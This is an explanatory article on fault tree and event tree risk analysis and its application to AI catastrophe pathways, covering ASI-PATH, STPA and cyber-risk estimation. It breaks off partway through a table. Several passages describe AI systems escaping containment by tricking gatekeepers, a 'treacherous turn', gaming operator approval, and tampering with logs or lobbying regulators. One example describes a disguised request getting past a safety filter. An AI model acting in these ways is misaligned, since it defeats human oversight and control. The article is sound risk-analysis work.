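# Fault Tree and Event Tree Analysis of AI Catastrophe Pathways

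## How fault trees and event trees work

Fault trees and event trees are diagrams for working out how an accident could happen and how likely it is. A fault tree begins with one unwanted outcome, such as the accidental launch of a missile, and traces it back through logic gates to the failures that could combine to cause it. An event tree begins with an event, such as a burst pipe, and follows it forward, through the success or failure of each safeguard, to its possible outcomes. Engineers use both in probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates accident probabilities from such trees and from failure data. Engineers on a US missile programme devised fault trees in the early 1960s, and in the 1970s a study of nuclear reactors combined the two. Since the 2010s, researchers have also drawn them for AI. One example is ASI-PATH, Barrett and Baum's fault tree of pathways to catastrophe from artificial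 superintelligence.

*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), published by the US nuclear regulator, is the standard text on fault tree analysis. It distinguishes two ways of reasoning about a system. An inductive analysis, such as an event tree, assumes that some part has failed and works forward to the consequences. A deductive analysis, such as a fault tree, assumes that the whole system has failed and works backward to the possible causes. Accident investigations are also deductive, but they start from a failure that has actually happened rather than a hypothetical one.

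### Drawing a fault tree

The top event, at the head of a fault tree, is the outcome that the analyst wants to prevent. If it is too general, the tree becomes unmanageable, and if it is too specific, the analysis leaves out most of the system. Vesely and colleagues suggest examples ranging from an airliner crash to a car that does not start when the driver turns the key.

Beneath the top event, the analyst writes its immediate causes, which are the nearest set of conditions that is both necessary and sufficient for it, rather than its root causes. The analyst then breaks down each cause in the same way until reaching basic events, the failures or conditions that the analyst does not break down further. How far to go is a matter of judgement, though for a tree that will include numbers it is sensible to stop at failures for which someone has data. Circles represent basic events, and diamonds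 represent events that the analyst has left undeveloped, either because they matter little or because nobody knows enough about them.

Logic gates connect the levels. An AND gate passes a failure upward only if all its inputs occur, and an OR gate passes one upward if any input does. Other gates, such as one that requires its inputs to occur in a fixed order, are special cases of these two.

Beginners often miss that the inputs to an AND gate together cause its output, while each input to an OR gate is the output itself, described more exactly. For example, two dead generators and a dead battery together cause a loss of power, so they belong under an AND gate. "The valve is closed because someone forgot to reopen it" belongs under an OR gate because it is one way for the valve to be closed, not a separate event that leads to it. Vesely and colleagues use this difference to check a tree. If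 an input to an OR gate seems to cause the output, the analyst has probably left out an AND gate and some further condition that the accident needs.

A finished fault tree covers only the faults that contribute to its top event and that the analyst found credible. It does not need numbers. Vesely and colleagues describe the fault tree as a qualitative model that is convenient to quantify.

### The arithmetic

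Suppose first that the inputs to a gate are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one does not change the chance of another. For an AND gate, multiply the probabilities. For an OR gate with inputs p₁ to pₙ, the probability of the output is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

or 1 − ∏(1 − p) for short. The reasoning is that at least one input occurs unless every one of them fails to occur. Two inputs of 0.1 and 0.05 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.145.

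Adding the input probabilities gives 0.15, which is nearly the same. Engineers call this the rare-event approximation. It overestimates the result because it double-counts cases in which two inputs occur together. Vesely and colleagues put the error within about ten percent as long as the result stays below 0.1. The approximation fails for large probabilities. Five inputs of 0.3 each add up to 1.5, which cannot be a probability, while the exact formula gives 0.83.

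An invented example illustrates both trees. An AI system runs a regional power grid, and about once in a hundred years (0.01 a year) it issues a command that would damage the grid. The grid has two barriers, which are safeguards meant to stop a path to harm. A software limit blocks dangerous commands but misses one in ten (0.1). A human operator must then approve any command that gets through, and wrongly approves one in five damaging commands (0.2). The 0.1 and 0.2 are probabilities of failure on demand, meaning the chance that a barrier fails when it is needed.

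The top event of the fault tree is "a damaging command takes effect". Below it is an AND gate with three inputs: the AI system issues the command, the limit fails to stop it, and the operator approves it. Multiplying the inputs gives 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002 a year, or once in 5,000 years. Only the first input is a yearly rate. The other two must be probabilities, because multiplying two yearly rates would give a figure that is no longer per year.

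The event tree instead works forward from its initiating event, the damaging command, which occurs 0.01 times a year. The path forks at each barrier. The limit stops the command nine times in ten (0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 a year). Otherwise the command reaches the operator, who refuses it four times in five (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.0008) or approves it (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002). The three outcomes add up to the original 0.01, which is a useful check on the arithmetic.

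Both trees give the same figure for the disaster. The event tree also shows the near misses, which a grid company would want to know about and the fault tree leaves out. For every command that does damage, the operator stops four others that got past the software. But the event tree doesn't explain why the software limit misses a command. To find out, an engineer can make "the limit misses the command" the top event of a small fault tree and use the result at that fork in the event tree. Large risk assessments combine the two this way, using an event tree for the course of the accident and a fault tree for how each barrier fails.

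### When one fault disables both barriers

The figure of 0.0002 depends on the barriers failing independently. Suppose instead that the software limit and the operator's screen use the same sensor data, and that there is a 0.05 chance the data is corrupted in a way that makes a damaging command look harmless to both. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several barriers at once. Vesely and colleagues give the examples of a technician who miscalibrates every sensor in a plant and a broken steam line that disables all the instruments in a control panel.

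The fault tree now looks like this:

```
A damaging command takes effect (AND)
├── The AI system issues the command       0.01 a year
├── The software limit fails (OR)
│   ├── it misses the command by itself    0.1
│   └── the shared data are corrupt        0.05
└── The operator's check fails (OR)
    ├── the operator misjudges it          0.2
    └── the shared data are corrupt        0.05
```

The corrupt data appear twice in the diagram but are one fault, so the probabilities at each gate can't simply be multiplied together. The limit fails with probability 0.145 and the operator's check with probability 0.24. Multiplying gives 0.01 × 0.145 × 0.24, or about 0.00035, which is half the correct value because it treats the corrupt data as two independent faults that must both occur.

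The remedy is to find the minimal cut sets before doing any arithmetic. A minimal cut set is a smallest set of basic events that together suffice for the top event; take away any member and the rest no longer do. Write A for the command, L for the limit's own failure, O for the operator's own misjudgement and C for the corrupt data, with a dot for "and" and a plus sign for "or". The tree then reads

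A·(L + C)·(O + C) = A·(L·O + L·C + C·O + C·C).

In this algebra C·C equals C, because requiring the same fault twice is the same as requiring it once. L·C and C·O then drop out, because C is enough without L or O. This leaves A·L·O + A·C, which gives two minimal cut sets: the command with two separate barrier failures, and the command with corrupt data.

The first cut set has a probability of 0.0002 and the second has a probability of 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, which add up to 0.0007. Subtracting the 0.00001 probability that all four events occur gives the exact answer, 0.00069 a year, or about once in 1,450 years. The OR formula would not have been exact either, because the two cut sets share event A and so are not independent.

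The event tree can account for the same fault if each fork uses the probability that applies on its path. If the limit has just missed a command, the data are more likely to be corrupt, so the operator's chance of failing rises from 0.24 to about 0.48.

| How the command ends | Independent barriers (per year) | With the shared fault (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| The software limit stops it | 0.009 | 0.00855 |
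| The limit misses it, the operator refuses it | 0.0008 | 0.00076 |
| Both barriers fail | 0.0002 | 0.00069 |

The shared fault is half as likely as the software limit's own failure, but it more than triples the risk. If the barriers were independent, making the software limit ten times less likely to fail would cut the risk tenfold. With the shared fault, the same improvement lowers the risk only from 0.00069 to about 0.00052, and the money would be better spent on a second source of data.

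Even without numbers, cut sets show single points of failure, which are the sets with only one member. Analysts usually list the short sets first because they tend to be the most likely. If every component has about a one in a thousand chance of failing, a set of two has a probability of about one in a million and a set of three about one in a billion. These figures hold only if the failures are independent, so a common cause can distort the estimates most for longer sets. Vesely and colleagues recommend tagging each component with attributes such as its manufacturer, location and maintenance crew, then searching for cut sets whose members all share a tag. They add that deciding which shared tags are real dangers is the hardest and slowest part.

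They sharply criticize analysts who multiply probabilities together to reach a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁶. A number that small means that the system will fail in some way the analyst left out. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, list fault and event trees among the classical tools that AI developers could adapt. They also criticize a related weakness in the AI literature, where published work on quantifying risk tends to overlook dependencies between events.

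### From missiles to reactors

The first fault trees dealt with the accidental launch of a Minuteman, a nuclear-armed intercontinental missile. Such an accident would be too catastrophic to learn about by experience, and the US Air Force had hired Bell Telephone Laboratories to study how it might happen. Ericson (1999) credited the technique to H. Watson of Bell Labs, working with A. Mearns around 1961, and EBSCO's *Fault tree analysis (FTA)* also names H. A. Watson. Boeing's 1963 *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* traces the idea to the laboratory's *Launch Control Safety Study* of 15 September 1962.

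The exercise soon grew large. Under that plan, seven contractors would each draw trees for the equipment they supplied, and one of them would combine the trees. The sample tree for an accidental launch has three main branches: something wrongly starts the launch sequence, random failures cause a launch without that sequence, or the two combine. One ground rule was deliberately pessimistic. If a fault could spread only through a part that was working normally, analysts had to assume that the part was working. They could not count on a second failure to block the first.

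The Bell study came too late to change the first Minuteman, which was already in production. But according to DeLong (1970), in *A Fault Tree Manual*, its results matched the observed data so closely that engineers used the technique in designing Minuteman II. Boeing became the technique's main promoter and sponsored a 1965 symposium on system safety in Seattle with the University of Washington. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety* reports that the company also adapted the method to aircraft, including its planned supersonic airliner.

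A calculation early in the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) reports that this result put NASA off quantitative risk analysis until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

Nuclear engineers were using fault trees by 1970, when Crosetti (1970) described the method for a contractor of the US Atomic Energy Commission in *Fault Tree Analysis with Probability Evaluation*. The method became well known through the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) call the study the first large-scale application of fault trees and event trees to catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system.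 Its main estimate, which later accidents would test, was that each reactor would have a core melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

Critics attacked the study, and in July 1977 the Commission set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group reported in September 1978. It could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it judged the stated margins of error far too narrow. It also criticized the peer review and the summary written for the public. Still, it concluded that the Commission could and should use the trees more widely.

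The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission first responded to the criticism in January 1979, with a policy statement that withdrew any past endorsement of the study's executive summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered a partial core melt. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* holds that the accident restored the study's credibility, because the study had identified key weaknesses that led to the accident. That supports using the trees to find weak spots, but it is little evidence for or against the figure of one in 20,000.

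After the accident, the nuclear industry began to use probabilistic risk assessment seriously. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission had been teaching the method to its staff and contractors since 1975, and in 1981 it published the course text as the *Fault Tree Handbook*, citing the Lewis group's recommendation as a reason. By February 1984 it was circulating draft guidance on how to use such assessments in regulation.

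## Drawing a tree for an AI catastrophe

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling methods. Jackson and colleagues note that the Code does not define these methods and that researchers have not agreed on what they are. An analyst drawing a tree for an AI catastrophe therefore has no official template to follow.

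### Fixing the top event

The top event should be something that people could recognise if it happened. ASI-PATH, the model in Barrett and Baum's *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), deliberately does not meet that standard. It traces how an artificial superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects, could cause a "major global catastrophe". Barrett and Baum don't define that term, because they see its definition as a moral question. They do assume that a superintelligence able to dominate the world is not a catastrophe merely by existing, though they call this assumption contestable. If losing control of the future were instead the catastrophe itself, the tree would not need the half about what the AI does with its power.

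A vague top event does little harm in a diagram without numbers, but experts who have to estimate its probability may each have a different event in mind. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths as an example of a catastrophe. California's law on the most advanced AI models, *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), sets a far lower threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

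The harm must also come from a single incident, so a tree for SB 53 would leave out harm that builds up over many small incidents. The incidents that count include help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control, according to a summary by the law firm Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

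The statute itself is worth checking. Goodwin's summary refers to harm that a model could "cause", and Jackson and colleagues mention deaths but not injuries. An analyst relying on these summaries could miss an attack in which the model was one cause among several, or one that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody.

Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, constrain or stop an AI system, needs an equally careful definition. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes two. (This is Steve Barrett, not the Anthony Barrett of ASI-PATH.) The EU Code's definition covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report's definition also requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". An afternoon in which a developer could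 not shut down its model would meet the first definition but not the second.

The top event also needs a time window, which neither ASI-PATH nor SB 53's definition supplies. A steady risk of 1% a year comes to about 10% over ten years and 39% over fifty, so two people who agree on the annual risk can give very different estimates if they have different periods in mind.

### Breaking the event down

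ASI-PATH describes one kind of scenario. People build a seed AI, which can improve its own hardware or software. This leads to a takeoff, a succession of ever more intelligent AIs, and then to a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage. That is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for enough power to dominate the world completely. The top three layers of the tree are:

```
A superintelligence causes a major global catastrophe (AND)
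├── It gains a decisive strategic advantage (AND)
│   ├── Superintelligence from an AI takeoff is possible
│   ├── People create a seed AI
│   └── Containment fails
└── Its actions are unsafe (AND)
    ├── Human attempts to make its goals safe fail
    ├── It does not make its own goals safe
    └── Nothing deters it from acting unsafely
```

All the gates here are AND gates, so the catastrophe needs all six conditions, and preventing any one would block this route. Not all six can be prevented, though. Whether a takeoff is possible is a fact about the world, so a probability for it measures only people's uncertainty. Bostrom argues that nothing could deter an AI with a decisive strategic advantage. If he is right, the last condition always holds, and requiring it does not lower the risk.

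Barrett and Baum then break down three of the conditions. A seed AI could be a new design or an emulation of a whole human brain. The new designs include an AI with roughly human-level general intelligence, one modelled partly on the brain, and one that specialises in coding and AI research but is below human level at most other things. Emulation requires scanning a brain, translating the scan into a digital model and running the model.

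Containment means anything that keeps an AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. It can fail because limits on takeoff don't work, whether the takeoff is hard (too fast for people to intervene) or soft (slow enough that they can). It can also fail because developers create a superintelligence without any containment, or because the superintelligence escapes, for instance by tricking its gatekeepers.

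For goal safety, the tree separates attempts that rely on mathematical proof before launch, attempts to train the AI towards safe goals during takeoff, and other attempts. Each can fail in five ways: nobody tries, the theory is wrong, the implementation is faulty, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Each failure can happen before or during takeoff, so this part of the tree has 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 bottom nodes.

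"Something else" is one of several catch-all nodes, along with those for other kinds of seed AI, other new designs and other safety measures. Including them is good practice because they leave room for causes that nobody has thought of. But they appear only in the lower layers, and the tree has no branch for a catastrophe that does not involve a superintelligence.

ASI-PATH also includes decision nodes, which ordinary fault trees lack. Barrett and Baum borrow them from influence diagrams, which show how choices affect uncertain events. The five decisions are whether to review risky research through boards, encourage safety research, enhance human abilities, confine the AI, and use some AIs to restrain others. The diagrams show only some of the nodes that each decision could affect, with a separate arrow to each because the effect may differ. For example, a review board might do more about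 a large project to build a brain-like AI than about an AI that emerged from existing computer networks.

The arrows also show dependencies. Review boards affect both whether people create a seed AI and whether they create a superintelligence without containment. A weak board would make both more likely, so multiplying the two probabilities as if they were independent would understate the risk.

Some of ASI-PATH's structure is dated. It assumes a seed AI with a launch date, whose designers build in its goals and perhaps prove beforehand that the goals will stay stable. Developers of current models fit them to data and, as Touzet and colleagues note, have no complete blueprint of their internal logic. The split between "before takeoff" and "during takeoff" is also less meaningful if capabilities grow through repeated training and release. The tree has no branch for people misusing an AI that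 works as intended, or for a society that gradually hands its decisions to AI. Its inclusion of an AI that specializes in AI research is less dated, since automating such research is now a practical concern.

### Choosing the gates

Choosing between AND and OR can matter more than any single probability, and it is easy to get wrong. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if takeoff limits fail *or* the containment of the superintelligence fails, but in the next sentence they describe an AI that takes off *and* is not contained. An AND gate fits their definition of containment better, since a superintelligence that people still contain has gained no decisive advantage. If the two failures were independent and each had a probability of 0.5, the AND gate would give 0.25 and the OR gate 0.75.

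Touzet and colleagues give an example with a similar problem. Their top event is an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. It occurs if AI generates convincing fakes (F) AND human oversight misses them (M) OR targeting delivers them to persuadable voters (T) OR recommendation algorithms amplify them (R). Without brackets, this would usually be read as F·M + T + R, in which amplification alone is enough to destabilise the election. They probably meant F·M·(T + R). If every branch has a probability of 0.5, the first formula gives 0.81 and the second 0.19.

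Sometimes nobody knows which gate is right. Barrett and Baum have a second diagram of goal safety, organised by safety measure, in which they label two gates "AND/OR?". The lower one joins the failures of four kinds of measure that developers could build in before launch: safe goals, stable goals, openness to further training, and other measures. An AND gate means that all four must fail, so any one of them is enough for safety. An OR gate means that a single failure is enough to make the AI unsafe, so developers need all four. If each fails independently with probability 0.5, the results are

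AND: 0.5⁴ = 0.0625

OR: 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375.

The upper gate joins failure before launch to failure during takeoff. If measures during takeoff also fail with probability 0.5, the four combinations of gates give these probabilities that goal safety fails:

| Measures before launch | Either stage is enough (AND) | Both stages are needed (OR) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the four is enough (AND) | 0.03 | 0.53 |
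| All four are needed (OR) | 0.47 | 0.97 |

The result ranges from 0.03 to 0.97 even though every input is 0.5. Barrett and Baum suggest giving each combination a probability. Equal weights would produce an average of 0.5, but reporting only that average would hide nearly all of the uncertainty.

Barrett and Baum observe that safe goals may be useless unless they are also stable, and that an AI open to further training may not need safe or stable goals at first. Both can be true, in which case neither gate is right. Failure would then require that the goals are unsafe *or* unstable, *and* that the AI resists training, *and* that the other measures fail. With the same inputs, the probability of failure is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

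The result also depends on whether the measures fail independently. If all four rested on the same theory and always failed together, an AND gate and an OR gate would both give 0.5.

### Deciding when to stop

An analyst can split any branch further. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that smaller steps are easier to estimate and to match with tests of AI capabilities, and that they show where a safeguard would help most. They also give two reasons to keep steps broad. An expert who judges whether a state's hackers will get into a network can draw on everything they know about such attacks, including routes that a detailed model would omit. Experts who estimate narrow steps may also each picture a different attack, and their combined answers may describe no attack that could really happen.

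Murray and colleagues use five rules of thumb:

- Keep splitting until an expert could estimate each step and the steps capture every way in which AI makes a difference.
- Avoid steps whose outcome would change the rest of the path.
- Leave out steps that would help an attacker but are not necessary.
- Leave out steps that could fail only for a reason already covered by an earlier step, since this would count the same failure twice.
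- Do not split a step if choosing the parts would introduce more error than estimating it whole. This is often the case when there are data on how often the step succeeds but not on how.

ASI-PATH is too detailed in places by the first rule, since it is hard to see who could estimate the chance that an adversary defeats a mathematically proven safety measure during takeoff. Detail also multiplies the dependencies that an analyst has to consider. Jackson and colleagues note that 5 parameters have 10 pairwise correlations and 10 parameters have 45. The 30 nodes at the bottom of ASI-PATH's goal-safety branch have 435.

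The second rule has a cost. It turns a tree into something closer to a chain, which is easier to estimate but can't show how an attack might change course. An event tree can, because each path has its own later events. Touzet and colleagues sketch one whose initiating event is the release of an AI model that can create convincing phishing schemes, without sufficient safeguards. Drawn out in full, it might look like this:

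```
A company releases the model without sufficient safeguards
├── Nobody adapts it for attacks: no attack
└── Someone adapts it for attacks
    ├── Existing defences detect the new method: attack stopped
    └── Existing defences miss it
        ├── Critical infrastructure holds: minor disruption
        └── The attack compromises it: widespread power failure
```

Each fork is a yes-or-no question, so its branches are mutually exclusive (only one can happen) and together cover every possibility. An analyst can therefore add the probabilities of different endings.

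Keeping branches exclusive takes more care when they describe kinds of future. A team at the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a programme for volunteer research projects, built an online tree for estimating the probability of existential catastrophe within a chosen period, such as 30 years. The tree first separates futures in which AI makes catastrophe more likely from those in which it does not. It then splits the first group by whether the danger comes mainly from one dominant AI or from several. Users enter the probability of each kind of future and the chance of catastrophe within it, and the tree multiplies each pair and adds the results. For example, if the danger comes from several AIs with probability 0.4 and from one with probability 0.6, and the chances of catastrophe are 0.1 and 0.2 respectively, the total is (0.4 × 0.1) + (0.6 × 0.2) = 0.16.

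If a user counts a group of AIs led by a single powerful one under both headings, the probabilities of the two kinds of future add up to more than 1, and the total is too high. The team avoids this by counting a future under "several" only if no single AI affects the risk more than all the others combined. Inputs to an OR gate can overlap because the OR formula corrects for the overlap, but simple addition does not. The team also calls its branches independent, which can't be true in the usual sense, because if one of two exclusive branches happens, the other cannot.

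Exclusive branches allow probabilities to be added, but they may not be the most useful branches. Later splits in the tree depend on whether a dominant AI has an internal model of the catastrophe and whether it expects to cause one. Some readers objected that these questions hardly affect their estimates, and that the tree leaves out the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment (making an AI's goals match human intentions). Still, the question of whether the AI expects a catastrophe led the team to consider a powerful and well-meaning AI that causes one by mistake, which they had not thought much about before. ASI-PATH has no obvious place for that scenario, because it traces unsafe actions to unsafe goals.

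### Looking for missing branches

People are poor at noticing what a tree leaves out. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested this with a tree of reasons why a car might not start. It had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, mischief, and "all other problems". Participants saw either the whole tree or a version without three of the branches, and estimated how many of 100 failures belonged under each branch they saw.

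People with no special knowledge of cars who saw the whole tree put about 8 of the 100 failures under "all other problems" and another 39 under the starting system, the ignition and mischief. A group that saw the tree without those three branches should therefore have put about 47 under "all other problems", but they put only 14 there. Experienced mechanics did better, but they still put only about half as many there as they should have.

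The researchers also found that splitting one branch into two made people think it more important, while adding detail had little effect. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for the missing probability and concluded that availability is a major reason. People judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and a pruned tree brings fewer to mind.

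In AI trees, an expert's figure for "other failure" is also likely to be too low, because nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, whereas mechanics have seen hundreds of cars that would not start. An analyst can unintentionally inflate a favourite risk by splitting it in two. Participants at Jackson and colleagues' workshop made the related point that if the chosen scenarios cover only part of the danger, the total is best read as a lower bound.

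A checklist drawn up separately from the tree can help analysts find pathways the tree leaves out. Chin describes risks along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether one AI or several are involved, and whether the path to harm is linear. He applies them to six kinds of catastrophe: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. ASI-PATH deals mainly with sudden loss of control, so the other five are places to look.

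Some safety engineers have a deeper objection. They argue that no list of branches would be complete enough, because accidents do not always come from broken parts. Barrett and colleagues argue that traditional methods work best when analysts can trace an accident to a faulty component and the system behaves predictably and does not learn. AI systems often do not meet these conditions, and they can cause harm even when every part works as intended.

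In the earlier power grid example, the operator wrongly approves one damaging command in five, and the tree treats that 0.2 as fixed. But after a year of approving thousands of harmless commands, the operator may barely read them. If the company also trains the AI system on which commands get approval, the system may learn to describe its commands in ways that win approval. Each change makes the other more likely. The 0.2 is then wrong even though no component has failed, and the tree can't update it because its branches don't loop back.

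An AI system may also affect the people and institutions meant to control it. *Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay named after a book by the MIT safety researcher Nancy Leveson, describes loss of control as a series of breaches that can reinforce one another. An AI system could tamper with the logs its developer relies on, or influence the politicians who regulate it. Automating AI research could also leave fewer human staff to notice and report problems.

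Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards, or dangerous states of the system, that could lead to them. Next, the analyst draws the control loops, which show who or what controls each process, through which actions, and with what feedback. The analyst then looks for control actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances and works out how each could come about. Touzet and colleagues give the example of an automated filter that checks a language model's answers. The unsafe action is approving a laboratory protocol after a user has disguised the request, while the human override is delayed. In the resulting loss scenario, a malicious user obtains instructions for making a new pathogen.

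STPA produces scenarios rather than probabilities, so it cannot show whether a risk is above or below a threshold. Barrett and colleagues apply it only to a simple control loop, and say they have not fully addressed multi-agent or self-improving AI systems. It is not known whether their framework would work for a superintelligence, the subject of ASI-PATH. Analysts can add feedback to a numerical model, but Jackson and colleagues warn that this greatly increases the number of parameters to estimate.

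It therefore makes sense to use both trees and STPA. Chin recommends traditional techniques for linear risks, such as a terrorist using AI to build a weapon, and methods like STPA for risks that involve feedback. An analyst can also use STPA first, to find ways control could fail, and then a tree, to work out how those failures combine. On the power grid, an analyst using STPA might find that the operator now approves commands out of habit. If tests showed that the operator approved three in five damaging commands, the tree's estimate, assuming independent barriers, would triple from 0.0002 to 0.0006 a year.

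## Finding probabilities for the branches

A grid company can learn how often its operator approves damaging commands by mixing a few test commands in with the real ones. Few branches of an AI catastrophe tree can be tested this way. For the rest, analysts have to rely on records of similar events or, where there are none, on arguments alone. AI-assisted cyberattacks are among the better documented risks, and loss of control is among the least documented.

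### Cyberattacks, which leave records

Murray and colleagues estimate risk in six steps, which they have tested mainly on cyberattacks. The first step is to choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Their lists of attackers, targets and attack types allow 560 combinations. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), cuts these to nine, mainly by dropping unrealistic, rare and near-duplicate ones. The nine range from amateurs redirecting invoice payments to elite state hackers stealing secrets.

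The second step is to split each scenario into four factors:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The yearly damage is 100 × 20 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $20 million. If AI raised all four factors by 50%, the damage would grow by a factor of 1.5⁴, or about fivefold. The chance of success is itself a product of probabilities, because an attacker must get through several stages, such as entering a network and then moving around inside it. Each stage's probability is conditional on success at the previous stage.

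The third step is to estimate the baseline, the damage these attackers would do without AI. Murray and colleagues used police and government data, news reports and security companies' figures, most of them from before attackers widely adopted AI. The records have large gaps because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often hide breaches. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* concludes that the data are too patchy to show an AI-driven rise directly, even though a rise of 20% could add $100 billion a year.

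An outside expert reviewed each baseline. To test this review, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, wrote false reasons to match, and sent the scenario to a cybersecurity expert. For example, they cut the chance that ransomware attackers manage to collect a firm's confidential files from 90% to 25%. The expert disputed all three values, but they had warned him that some might be false, and he said only that one of them, which they had raised from 70% to 90%, seemed a little high. They published only his comments on the three false values, so readers can't see how often he also objected to genuine ones.

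The fourth step is to choose a measure of what an AI system can do. The cyber study uses two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies paid rewards. Neither tests social engineering (tricking people), although some of the scenarios depend on it.

In the fifth step, experts connect the benchmark to the tree. They suppose that a given benchmark task is the hardest one an AI system can reliably solve, and estimate the probability that an attacker with that system would get through a given stage. They give a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within the range. They answer alone, discuss their reasons as a group, and answer again.

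Getting estimates from experts takes a lot of work. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine took part. A single scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, had ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so a full set was 50 estimates per expert in each round. SaferAI, the organisation behind the method, says in its post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* that one scenario costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks. For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five different experts.

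The sixth step is Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation with randomly drawn inputs to show how uncertainty in the inputs affects the result. The computer picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values and starts again. Using one expert at a time preserves correlations between estimates, since an expert who expects AI to help with one stage may expect it to help with others.

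Simulation also avoids the mistake of multiplying best guesses. Suppose an expert thinks there are probably 20 groups of attackers, but there could be as few as 10 or as many as 150. The formula Murray and colleagues use for such quantities gives an average of (10 + 4 × 20 + 150) / 6 = 40, twice the best guess.

With the AI of late 2025, the estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. The estimate fell for elite espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. Part of that fall is probably an artefact, because some baseline estimates had a long upper tail and Claude often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ranges, which lowers the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The breakdown by attack step may be more useful. For ransomware attacks on small firms,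 SaferAI reports that gaining administrator rights was a bigger obstacle than moving through the network for attackers without AI, but a smaller one for attackers with it.

The study's "current" results are dated because they assume an AI system that solves 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly every Cybench task when allowed repeated attempts. For factors tied to Cybench, the study's estimates for a system that can solve every task are now the better guide, and they imply a much higher risk. But success on Cybench does not show that models have also mastered BountyBench.

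Hugely destructive computer worms, programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves, are rarer than ransomware attacks, so estimates of their probability depend more on judgement. In a 2025 pilot survey for GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, cybersecurity experts and forecasters estimated the chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that AI would let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers build elite hacking tools. Whether AI will do so is a separate branch with its own probability.

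### Loss of control, which has no baseline

The third step of the method does not apply to loss of control, because that risk does not exist without AI. SaferAI describes its approach to loss of control as "more qualitative in nature".

In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) assigned probabilities to the six main conditions in ASI-PATH and multiplied them. They set three of these probabilities to 1: that a takeoff is possible, that people create a seed AI, and that nothing deters the superintelligence. They based the other three on a published disagreement between Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel.

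On containment, Bostrom warns of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to take over. Goertzel thinks a weaker AI could not sustain such a complicated lie, and that people would notice its bad values in time. On whether people can give an AI safe goals, Bostrom thinks human values are very hard to instil, while Goertzel thinks they are only somewhat harder to learn than other things. On whether an AI would make its own goals safe, Bostrom expects it to protect its existing goals, because changing them would make them less likely to be achieved. Goertzel suggests that superintelligent minds may converge on shared values, though he admits that people might find some of these abhorrent.

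Baum and colleagues turned each position into a probability and gave it a weight according to how convincing they found it:

| Condition | If Bostrom is right | If Goertzel is right | Weight on Bostrom | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.51 |
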